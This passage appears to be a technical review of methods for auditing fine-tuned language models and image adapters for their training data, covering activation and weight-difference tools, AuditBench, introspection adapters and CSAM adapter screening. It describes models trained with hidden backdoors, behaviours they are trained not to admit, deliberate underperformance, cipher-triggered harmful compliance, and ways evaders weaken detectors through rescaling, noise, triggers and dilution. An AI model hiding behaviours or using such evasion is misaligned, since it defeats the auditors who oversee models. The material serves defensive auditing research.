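| Whole conversation | Counting | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Whole conversation | Comparison models | 3.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Doctor's answers only | Counting | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
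| Doctor's answers only | Comparison models | 11.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Patients usually reveal their gender in their own messages. A model fine-tuned only on the doctors' answers learns little about writing those messages, so the patients it generates largely reflect the base model, which made 64% of them female. The 1.5-point error at a true share of 70% is therefore mostly a coincidence. Running the same count on the base model would reveal this.

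Comparison models reduce the error, but Huang and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the base model, the training procedure and the dataset's size. The auditor also needs similar records that differ from the trainer's only in the share of women. When they trained the comparison models from the wrong base model, the error for fine-tunes on answers alone rose from about 7 points to about 20 at true shares of 30% and 70%.

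Less common properties were sometimes harder to estimate. Childbirth came up in 10.6% of the medical conversations, but the counting method's estimates were off by 4.6 to 7.0 percentage points, even when the trainer had used whole conversations. Childbirth came up in only 0.28% of the unmodified Llama-3's conversations, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model avoid the subject. If so, counting may also underestimate the share of other sensitive material in a fine-tune's training data.

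## Blind tests in which an investigator must name the training data

A classifier can only choose among the kinds of content its makers included, but a hub that receives an undocumented fine-tune may not know what to look for. Some researchers therefore run blind tests, in which they give a fine-tune to an investigator, usually an AI agent, and ask it to describe what the fine-tune learned in training. The researchers know the answer and grade the description.

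### The shift that appears on any text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for a change that fine-tuning makes to the model's activations whatever the input is about. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tune on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations h at each of the first five tokens.
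2. For each position j, average the difference over all the texts: δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tune,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ).
3. Translate δⱼ into words. The researchers give the model a prompt that repeats items ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. They replace the activations at the question mark with a scaled copy of δⱼ and note which words the model now finds most likely.
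4. Steer the fine-tune by adding a scaled copy of δⱼ at every token while it answers ordinary prompts. The scale is as large as possible without making the answers incoherent.

If fine-tuning moves two activations by (3, 1) on a football report, (3, −2) on a recipe and (3, 1) on a court ruling, the average change is (3, 0). The second activation's changes depend on the text and cancel out, leaving only the change common to all three texts.

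For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the translated words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

The test covered 33 fine-tunes with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that present false claims as fact, like those Brzozowski and colleagues used. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six on a game of guessing a secret word, and one on number sequences that made it favour cats. The investigator, GPT-5, received the translated words and 20 pairs of steered and unsteered answers, but no hint about the subject of the training data. It could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A second AI model graded GPT-5's description of the training data from 1 to 5.

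| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To get a grade of 2, the agent only has to identify the broad training objective. For models trained on false claims, this means naming the core topic, and for those trained on bad advice, it means noticing either the subject or that the advice is bad. In one case, the agent got a 3 for describing a model trained on false baking tips as a model for technical culinary instruction. The 33 fine-tunes also come from only 12 training sets, most of them used on several base models, so the 91% is less certain than it would be with 33 unrelated datasets.

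The method does not need the exact starting model. For ten of the false-claim fine-tunes, Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison using the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that was fine-tuned. The agent did about as well, even though the difference now also included the effects of chat training.

### The right trait and the wrong data

The cat model was trained only on lists of numbers. As in the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues, the numbers came from another model with the preference. The translated words still included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent worked out the preference without asking any questions.

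In one graded example, the agent concluded that someone had fine-tuned the model "for cat- and pet-centered content" and received the top grade of 5. The grade is correct under the rules for this model, which reward naming the preference the model learned. But the description is false as a statement about the training data, which contained no cat material. If the hub prohibited cat content, it would wrongly accuse the trainer of using it. The description would also give no sign of training on another company's outputs, if that were the actual offence.

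A hub could still refuse the model because of the trait it learned. But a hospital that found that the model leaned strongly towards heart disease would have to follow up with a dataset test on its own cardiology notes.

### Better questions

The chat-only agent's 39% may understate what an investigator can learn without looking inside the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen tools on 56 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B. Each fine-tune has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to admit it. The agent succeeds if any of its ten final guesses is right.

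| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts by a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with prompts by a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the text the model generates. Text completion has the model continue a raw passage without the chat format, which often produces text resembling its training documents. The tool helped the agent when a second AI model generated many varied prompts. It didn't help when the agent had to write its own passages, partly because the agent never tried it in two thirds of those runs.

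Having the model write the user's side of a conversation can expose its training data quite directly. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Agents limited to chatting with the model rarely found it. When agents had a tool that made the model write user messages, many of the generated users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agents identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

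Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. When they had taught behaviours through documents and used the weaker training against confession, agents using text completion identified 86.6% of the behaviours. When the researchers had used example conversations and the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest group, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%.

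Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried an even simpler approach. They gave the base model and the fine-tune the same 1,000 real user prompts, had an AI model list the differences between each pair of answers, and grouped the differences that recurred. For a fine-tune trained on risky financial advice, this method correctly found that the model gives harmful advice. On 500 new prompts, harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases, and it came from the fine-tune every time.

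The method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The differences it found were shorter answers, factual errors and repetitive text. These were real side effects of fine-tuning, but an auditor could easily mistake them for signs of a low-quality dataset. Few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, so comparing more answers to the same sort of prompt would not have helped.

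### Monitoring directions in the weight difference

WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), uses singular value decomposition to split the weight difference into terms σuvᵀ, as the image classifier by Africa and colleagues does. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions u from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. While the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely the activations at each token align with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values so far and flags any input whose values fall outside that range.

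The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary inputs. If the inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false flag is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and a million inputs, this bound is about 0.26%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. In eight of nine set-ups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations. It flagged 67% in the ninth, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were also common in ordinary conversations. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs in every set-up.

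These are error rates per input, so they do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model has a backdoor. WeightWatch also can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. A company running the model can wait for that, but a hub deciding whether to publish a file would have to find the trigger by luck.

The directions can also point to a subject that training suppressed. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models trained to forget, respectively, the Harry Potter books, hazardous biology and hacking, and harmful content in general. WeightWatch flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of the conversations about those subjects, with false-positive rates of at most 1.8%. If biology questions set off the monitor, an auditor could not tell from this alone whether the trainer had taught the model dangerous biology or trained the model to forget it.

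### Adapters that produce a description

An auditor can also train an extra adapter that makes a fine-tune describe its own training. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They make thousands of fine-tunes Mᵢ with known descriptions yᵢ, place the same new adapter A on top of each, and train only A, so as to minimise

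average of −log P(yᵢ | question), under the model Mᵢ with A added

If A learns a general way of turning weight changes into words, it should also work on a fine-tune it has not encountered.

In the first experiment, each of 4,760 small adapters made a model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only after a trigger containing a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained A on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100 by asking, "What topic were you trained on?" An AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with A and 1.21 without it. When another AI model instead guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions, the average was 1.38, because the models behaved normally without the trigger. With A, the average stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from A's training data.

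In the second experiment, each fine-tune had trained on 100 invented news stories about the same event, and A had to produce the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. But neither version of A could do the other's job:

| Adapter A trained on | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter A | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, and those for Gemma3-4B were similar. A version trained to report the trigger got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. So an auditor could learn that a model has a hidden behavior related to basketball without learning what triggers it.

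In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the narrowness with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. They made 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including harmless and harmful role-play, backdoors and odd habits that appear in only a small share of answers. They then trained the adapter a second time to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

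An agent with this adapter succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. Since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, the advantage over good prompting may be as little as one percentage point. Using the adapter on a new fine-tune takes few resources, but a different base model requires a new adapter, trained on hundreds of new fine-tunes.

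Shenoy and colleagues also made nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher and behave normally otherwise. Inspecting the training file might not reveal this attack, because its harmful examples are encrypted. The researchers collected the adapter's answers to a fixed list of questions and had another AI model pick the five most likely behaviours. In 57.8% of the runs, those five included complying with harmful requests. The adapter's answers never mentioned a cipher, so even an auditor who learned that the model complies would have missed the encryption, the most distinctive feature of the training data.

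### False accusations

All 33 models in the first study and all 56 in AuditBench had something planted in them, so the investigators' success rates don't show how often they would report finding something in a model with nothing planted in it.

AuditBench's scoring adds to the problem, because an agent with one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit. Suppose a hub let an agent make ten guesses about every upload, and each wrong guess had a 1% chance of naming a prohibited subject. If the guesses were independent, the agent would accuse nearly 10% of innocent uploaders.

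The closest thing to a false-positive rate comes from Shenoy and colleagues' test on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which have other faults but not this one. At that rate, ten independent answers from a model without the fault would include at least one false confession 82% of the time. An auditor should therefore ignore single confessions and compare the frequency of the claim with its frequency in comparable models.

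The details were often wrong even for the two models that did misbehave. A typical answer was that the model answered questions about current events incorrectly unless the user gave a password. Neither model behaved this way, though the adapter's training examples included this kind of behavior. An auditor who took such an answer literally would waste time looking for a nonexistent password and news questions.

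Shenoy and colleagues say they had no harmless fine-tunes of Llama 70B to use as a control. They might have used the 100 harmless role-play models that make up one of their training categories, which they left out of this adapter's training. They did apply an introspection adapter to the unmodified base model, and many of the behaviours it reported were false and copied from the adapter's training examples. Goel and colleagues' adapter could make the same error, because the correct answer in every one of its training examples was a topic or headline, never "nothing".

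Adding harmless models to the training set, the obvious remedy, may reduce detection. When Shenoy and colleagues included them, the adapter correctly described one group of harmful behaviours in AuditBench less often, with the rate falling from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples make the adapter less likely to report harm.

Narrower questions may work better. Another version of the adapter, trained partly on yes-or-no questions, was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour. A hub that screens for one kind of content could use such a question, after measuring the false-positive rate on harmless fine-tunes of the same base model.

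Other tools produce false leads. Steering towards honesty made AuditBench models claim faults they did not have, and agents wasted effort investigating these claims. That is probably why the agents did worse with the tool than without it.

### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

Nearly all the models in these tests are narrow fine-tunes, whose training examples share a subject, a habit or a format. Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a pretrained model into a general chat assistant, covers many subjects. Whether any of these results apply to a real audit may depend on this difference.

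Minder and colleagues think the traces they found are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes even on the first words of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tune's activations along the direction δ with the base model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated data into the training set removes most of the trace, and many ordinary datasets would contain such a mix by accident.

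They then applied the Activation Difference Lens to the official chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found no clear trace of chat training. The only apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", that an AI grader judged relevant for one model. The researchers did not have the real training data, so they could not tell whether the phrases reflected it.

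Results were intermediate for three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. Their training sets were more varied than those of the test models, and the traces were weak. An agent that saw only the activation differences still clearly outperformed a chat-only agent with 50 questions. When the first agent could also ask five questions, it did no better than the chat-only agents. It could send only text to these models, and it often guessed correctly at first but abandoned the guess after asking them to describe images it had not supplied.

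AuditBench fits this pattern. Some of its models were taught a hidden behaviour with conversations, half of which were ordinary chat, and others with synthetic documents that were all about the behaviour. Tools that use activations helped only with the models trained on documents. The two kinds of training data also differ in format, so the ordinary chat may not fully explain the result. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour arises from varied training.

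WeightWatch found some traces of broad training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, an AI model summarised the ten conversations with the highest alignment and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. As these counts suggested, Qwen used emoji most often when given 50 suitable prompts, in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The counts did not predict the gap between OLMo and Llama.

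OLMo's developer publishes its fine-tuning data, so the researchers could check the summaries against a sample of 3,000 examples:

| Subject | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning data | Directions that mention it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |

The ranges cover the two stages of OLMo's fine-tuning. WeightWatch detected Midjourney prompts, which made up about one example in a thousand, but missed politics, which was at least 13 times as common. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some training data doesn't change the model's behaviour much. The test conversations may also partly explain the Midjourney result, because a subject that is common in them can appear at the extreme of some direction whatever the training data. Summaries for randomly chosen directions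 would show how often this happens.

An adapter trained on pictures of one person is narrow, so it plausibly carries traces like those in the test models, although these studies used only models that write text. A medical assistant trained on a broad mixture that includes 2% stolen patient records is closer to the OLMo case, where a blind investigator can miss a subject entirely. Finding no trace of the records in such a model would be very weak evidence that the trainer did not use them.

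## Results on adapters taken from public hubs

In most experiments so far, researchers made the fine-tunes themselves, so they knew the training data. Adapters on public hubs come from strangers with different software, base models and habits, and usually only the maker knows what the training set contained. This makes it hard even to measure how well a test works, because someone first has to establish which uploads are harmful.

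### What uploaders disclose

Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters and found that the amount of documentation depends largely on the training software. The 21% with detailed records came from a program that stores the optimizer, learning rate, dataset information and caption statistics in the file. Another 45% came from a program that stores much less. A thin record therefore doesn't show that the uploader is hiding something. Uploaders can also change the records, so a detailed one doesn't prove that they are hiding nothing. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that an adapter sometimes contains captions or filenames from its training images, but that makers can often remove them entirely.

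Africa and colleagues also searched the 13,224 detailed records for signs of hidden content. They found a rare trigger word in 12.4% of the records. Only 22 adapters (0.2%) combined a rare trigger with added ordinary images, which keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. Hobbyists use the same method to teach a model one person's face, so these adapters may contain nothing hidden. But a trainer who hides content could also delete the record, so the low count is weak evidence of how common hidden content is.

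Other kinds of models are also poorly documented. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined the Hugging Face models with at least one "like" in August 2025 and the models they were built on. They could link only about 26% of these 152,246 models to a training dataset. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) gives a higher figure of 39% for a sample of 97,940 models.

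An auditor who knows a dataset's name may be unable to find the dataset, and even after identifying it may be unable to tell whether the trainer had permission to use it. Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names they found to an actual dataset on the hub. Of the 1,015 datasets they checked that were labelled as reusable by almost anyone, only 2.3% included both the licence text and a copyright notice.

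### Adapters of real people

The largest counts of potentially harmful adapters concern real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on CivitAI by December 2024. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and four fifths were LoRA adapters. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar number, 33,804, which was 15.27% of its CivitAI sample. Hawkins and colleagues found far fewer on Hugging Face, where 197 of the 5,158 image models they examined were for making pictures of an identifiable person.

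Both studies relied on what uploaders wrote. For this kind of adapter, the label is fairly good evidence about the training data, because an adapter named after an actress was almost certainly trained on pictures of her. But the label doesn't show whether she consented or whether the pictures were sexual. Only 77 of the 34,439 models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw", while 4,998 were tagged "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders disguise a model's purpose to stay within the hub's rules.

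These counts no longer match what CivitAI hosts, because it has since removed models of real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that some users tried to archive the models before the removal, and that the models' makers can upload them to other sites.

*What Lurks Within?* (2025) tested whether an auditor can confirm an adapter's subject without relying on its label. Its method, PAIA, adds noise to a few pictures of the suspected subject and measures how well the model predicts that noise with and without the adapter. Unrelated pictures show how large a difference is normal. The researchers tested PAIA on 690 popular CivitAI adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ten pictures of each adapter's subject and ten unrelated ones. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

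| Category | Adapters | Correct subject detected | Unrelated subject wrongly detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Celebrities | 174 | 93.1% | 5.2% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.6% | 2.8% |
| Video games | 192 | 97.4% | 5.7% |
| Films | 179 | 93.9% | 8.4% |

An actor who suspects one adapter might tolerate a 5.2% false-positive rate. At that rate, a hub that compared every upload with 1,000 celebrities would get about 52 false matches per adapter. Many errors involved related subjects, such as two characters from the same film, or different subjects by the same maker. The researchers also excluded adapters for artistic styles, which have no single subject to detect.

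PAIA needs sample pictures of the subject, so a hub can't lawfully use it to look for child abuse material.

### The test on CSAM adapters

Known CSAM adapters are much rarer than celebrity adapters. In Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), which covers April 2024 to April 2025, CivitAI reports removing 282 hosted models because they could produce CSAM or other child exploitation material. By October 2024, it had also blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI Progress Reports*.

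The 282 models are only those that CivitAI found. It relied on user reports and reviews of descriptions, tags, filenames and sample images, and did not yet test new uploads for the capability. The number also doesn't show how many makers trained on abuse images, since a model's capability may come from its base model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the most direct field test, using Gaussian probing, which classifies an adapter by the activations it produces from random noise. They first tried to separate adult from ordinary adapters among about 1,000 SDXL uploads from CivitAI. The AUC was 0.924 for probing and 0.920 for raw weights, down from almost perfect results for both on random test adapters in the laboratory.

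Part of that success came from the training settings the makers tended to choose. The adult adapters had a median rank of 64 and a median learning rate of 0.0002, both twice the values for ordinary adapters. A classifier that used only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as one that used the raw weights. So a test can score well on real uploads without detecting much about their content.

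For the main test, the researchers compared about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI with the CSAM adapters, of which 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. A classifier labelled each adapter as ordinary, adult or CSAM. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on some of the adapters and tested it on the rest.

Gaussian probing detected every CSAM adapter for all three generators. Classifiers using raw weights did much worse, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.87, probably because they had a very large number of features and only a few dozen cases to learn from.

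The classifier wrongly labelled 4.21% of the ordinary adapters for FLUX as CSAM, compared with less than 1% of those for each of the other two generators. The paper is less clear about the false-positive rate on adult adapters. Its text gives 1.90% for FLUX and implies that this was the highest rate, but a figure caption gives a range of 2–4% across the generators. An auditor should therefore allow for a rate of up to about 4% on adult adapters too.

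If about half of the 1,000 comparison adapters were ordinary, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.21% rate is roughly 2.6% to 6.4%. Because of limits on computing and security, the FLUX test also used only four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other generators. More samples might reduce the errors. The FLUX result matters most for a hub like the one Africa and colleagues surveyed, where 68.7% of the adapters were for FLUX models and only 4.0% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

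### Uncertain labels

The researchers suggest that some of the adult adapters counted as false positives may be undetected CSAM adapters. They collected adult adapters by searching for sexual keywords and checking that at least one sample image was sexual. Neither step would reveal whether the maker had also trained on abuse images, and the researchers could not lawfully generate pictures to find out. They treat the flagged ordinary adapters as true errors.

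If half of the flagged adult adapters were in fact CSAM adapters, the false-positive rate for that group would be about half the published figure. But the classifier would also have learned from mislabelled examples to treat some CSAM adapters as adult ones, which could make it miss similar adapters later. An authorised body would have to investigate the flagged files to settle this.

Outsiders also cannot check the CSAM labels, because Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold how they obtained and verified those adapters to avoid helping anyone find them. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means readers cannot tell whether the CSAM adapters came from CivitAI, as all the ordinary and adult ones did. If they came from somewhere else, with different software and training habits, the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the source. A fairer test would include harmless adapters from the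 same places as the CSAM ones.

### How much a perfect score proves

Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an article for MIT News, describes the result as 100% accuracy in identifying CSAM adapters. The 100% is the true-positive rate, or recall, and doesn't count the clean adapters that the test flagged. Recall on a few dozen cases is also uncertain. If the true recall is R, the chance of catching all n cases is Rⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of R at which that chance falls to 5%:

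Rⁿ = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/n)

| Generator | CSAM adapters caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 84.7% |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 91.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96.0% |

A test that misses 15% of CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18.

The formula assumes the cases are independent, but on hubs a few people often make many of the adapters. Hawkins and colleagues found that one CivitAI user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models. If three people had made all 18 CSAM adapters with three fixed recipes, the result would be closer to three successes than to 18, which would give a lower bound of only 37%. The score would be even less informative if the training and test groups both included adapters by the same maker.

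The bounds also apply only to adapters like those tested. An adapter from a new community, or one whose maker tried to avoid detection, might be harder to catch. Suriyakumar and colleagues claim only that the groups are separable in this data, not that detection would be near-perfect in practice. They plan to test a larger set of adapters.

### Screening for rare cases

Suppose a hub screens 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are CSAM adapters, with a test that catches every one. At the false-positive rate for ordinary FLUX adapters, the test also flags 4.21% of the 99,900 clean uploads, or about 4,206. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then

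100 / (100 + 4,206) = 2.3%

The table shows how this changes with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | CSAM adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.21% | 100 | 4,206 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Missing some real cases barely changes these figures. If the test caught only 85 of the 100, precision at a 4.21% false-positive rate would fall from 2.3% to 2.0%. The rarity of real cases matters much more. If the 100,000 uploads included ten real cases instead of 100, precision would be 0.24%.

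Nobody knows what share of models and adapters were trained on abuse images. The sample in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* implies that CivitAI had at least about 221,000 models and adapters. The 282 removals would be 0.13% of that, or roughly one in 800, which is close to the one in 1,000 assumed here. This is only a rough guide because the figures cover different periods, and CivitAI counted only models it had discovered, some of which may never have been trained on abuse images.

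A precision of 2.3% is far too low to treat a flag as an accusation, but the test could still save a lot of work. In the example, it narrows 100,000 files to 4,306 without missing a CSAM adapter. About one in 43 of the flagged files is a CSAM adapter, compared with one in 1,000 of all the files.

Reaching 50% precision would require a false-positive rate of 0.1%. As with single records, showing that a test has a rate that low would take about 3,000 clean cases with no false flags, more than the field test had. The classifier in that test also picked the most likely of the three groups. A stricter threshold for CSAM would produce fewer false flags but might miss some of the cases the classifier caught.

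### Adding a second check

A hub could run a second test on the 4,306 flagged adapters and keep only those that both tests flag. Suppose the second test catches 95% of the CSAM adapters and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it wrongly flags about 42 of the 4,206 clean adapters. The hub is left with 95 CSAM adapters and 42 clean ones, so precision rises from 2.3% to 69%.

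This improvement depends almost entirely on independence. The second test might have a false-positive rate of 1% on clean adapters in general but a much higher one on those that have already fooled the first test:

| Share of the first test's false flags that the second repeats | Clean adapters flagged by both | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (independent) | 42 | 69% |
| 10% | 421 | 18% |
| 50% | 2,103 | 4.3% |

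Two tests on the same weights could easily share errors. An adapter trained on sexual pictures of young-looking adults may resemble a CSAM adapter in both its weights and the activations it produces. If both classifiers were trained on the same few dozen CSAM adapters, they may also both rely on irrelevant traces of how those adapters' makers work. Errors can also cluster by maker, as in the PAIA test, so an innocent person with an unusual training recipe could have hundreds of adapters flagged by both tests.

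Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart the average activations from different sets of noise samples, and the classifiers failed. Running Gaussian probing again with new noise would therefore mostly repeat the first run's mistakes.

Combining different methods is more promising. Africa and colleagues got better results on harmless adapters by combining Gaussian probing with their own weight-based test. When they used whichever method was more confident about each adapter, they chose the weight-based test 52% of the time, and they conclude that the two methods carry "partly independent signal". But better average performance doesn't show how many false flags the methods share, especially on sexual content, which this comparison left out.

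Evidence from outside the weights, such as the description, the sample images or the uploader's history, is likely to produce different errors from tests on the weights. An adapter wrongly flagged by its weights will often have an ordinary description. But the uploader of a correctly flagged adapter can write an ordinary description too, so a hub that required both kinds of evidence would let that adapter through. Requiring flags from two tests on the weights also lowers recall. If each test independently catches 85% of the real cases, both will flag only 72% of them.

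A hub can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same clean adapters and counting how many both flag. It would need about 6,000 clean adapters with no joint flags to show, at 95% confidence, that the combined false-positive rate is below 0.05%. At a rate of 0.05%, the hub in the example would still wrongly flag about 50 of its 99,900 clean uploads.

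## How the signals hold up when the trainer hides the data

The field tests used adapters as their makers had uploaded them. If hubs announced that they screen weights, some uploaders would have a reason to disguise their files, and tests that work now might miss more. Researchers have tried mild versions of this on several of their own tests by changing the weights, the data or the training method and measuring again. Most of these changes lead to missed detections. Many are also changes that trainers make for ordinary reasons, so they affect how an auditor should read a result even when nobody is hiding anything.

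### Changes to the weights

On CivitAI, makers of adult adapters tended to use settings that produce larger weight changes, and classifiers based on raw weights partly relied on this. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to separate adult from ordinary SDXL adapters, then removed this clue by testing them on versions in which every layer's change had the same overall size, or norm.

The AUC for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, and its margin of error grew from ±0.012 to ±0.095. If the scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 37% to about 17%. The AUC for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

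The false-positive rate for raw weights also rose by 20%, though the paper doesn't say whether this means percentage points. The classifier hadn't changed, so the extra false positives must have come from ordinary adapters that the researchers had also altered. In a real evasion, only trainers with something to hide would alter their adapters, and the main harm would be missed cases. The test is also realistic only if the altered adapters still work. Rescaling layers by different amounts generally changes what a model computes, so some may have worked less well than the originals.

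Africa and colleagues tried a wider range of changes on their age adapters. Their classifier uses u₁, the strongest output direction of each layer's weight change.

| Change to the weights | AUC for apparent age |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.992 |
| Whole adapter rescaled | 0.992 |
| Layer norms equalised | 0.992 |
| Precision reduced to 16 or 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Precision reduced to 4 bits | 0.990 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
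| Random noise twice as large | 0.971 |

The two results for rescaling and equal norms were guaranteed, because u₁ doesn't depend on the strength of a layer's change.

If the adapter's change has a single direction, random noise shifts u₁ only slightly, because the noise spreads over many directions. In a 1,024 × 1,024 layer, noise with the same overall size as the adapter's change has a largest singular value only about a sixteenth of that size, so the bound on the angle given earlier limits the shift to about four degrees.

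A stable AUC doesn't guarantee that a hub's threshold still works. If a change lowered every adapter's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a hub that kept its old threshold would catch fewer offenders.

These changes are also generic, and someone who understood the classifier might find more effective ones. Africa and colleagues found two more techniques that were "moderately effective" and withheld the details to avoid helping evaders. The published figures are therefore an upper bound on how robust u₁ is. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only one kind of manipulation, and they ask anyone who finds a weakness in their method to report it privately and publish only after its users have a fix. This sensible policy means that known weaknesses may be missing from the literature for some time.

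### Hidden and diluted subjects

A trainer can instead hide a subject behind a trigger word. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters to learn apparent age only in connection with a trigger, and 60 to learn it openly. Using u₁, they distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUC of 1.00 for the open adapters and 0.83 for the hidden ones.

The paper compares its AUC of 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but 0.33 is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however many groups there are. The hidden adapters still carry a clear signal, though a weaker one than the comparison with 0.33 makes it seem.

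The signal was strongest for children, with an AUC of 0.96, and weakest for youths, at 0.68. If the 60 adapters were divided evenly, each group had only 20, so the youth result has a margin of error of about ±0.15 and is only just distinguishable from guessing.

The classifier also told hidden adapters from open ones perfectly. A hub might use this to choose files for closer inspection, but hobbyists train harmless adapters the same way, so being classified as hidden is not evidence of prohibited data.

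A trainer can also hide a subject by making it a small part of the training set. Africa and colleagues mixed pictures of faces into unrelated image sets and tried to distinguish adapters trained on these mixtures from ones trained on no faces. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up 5–10% of the images and 1.00 when they made up half. Assuming normal curves again, these lower AUCs mean finding only 13% to 25% of such adapters at a 1% false-positive rate. The earlier test on mixtures of ages showed that finding a few child faces among adult ones is harder.

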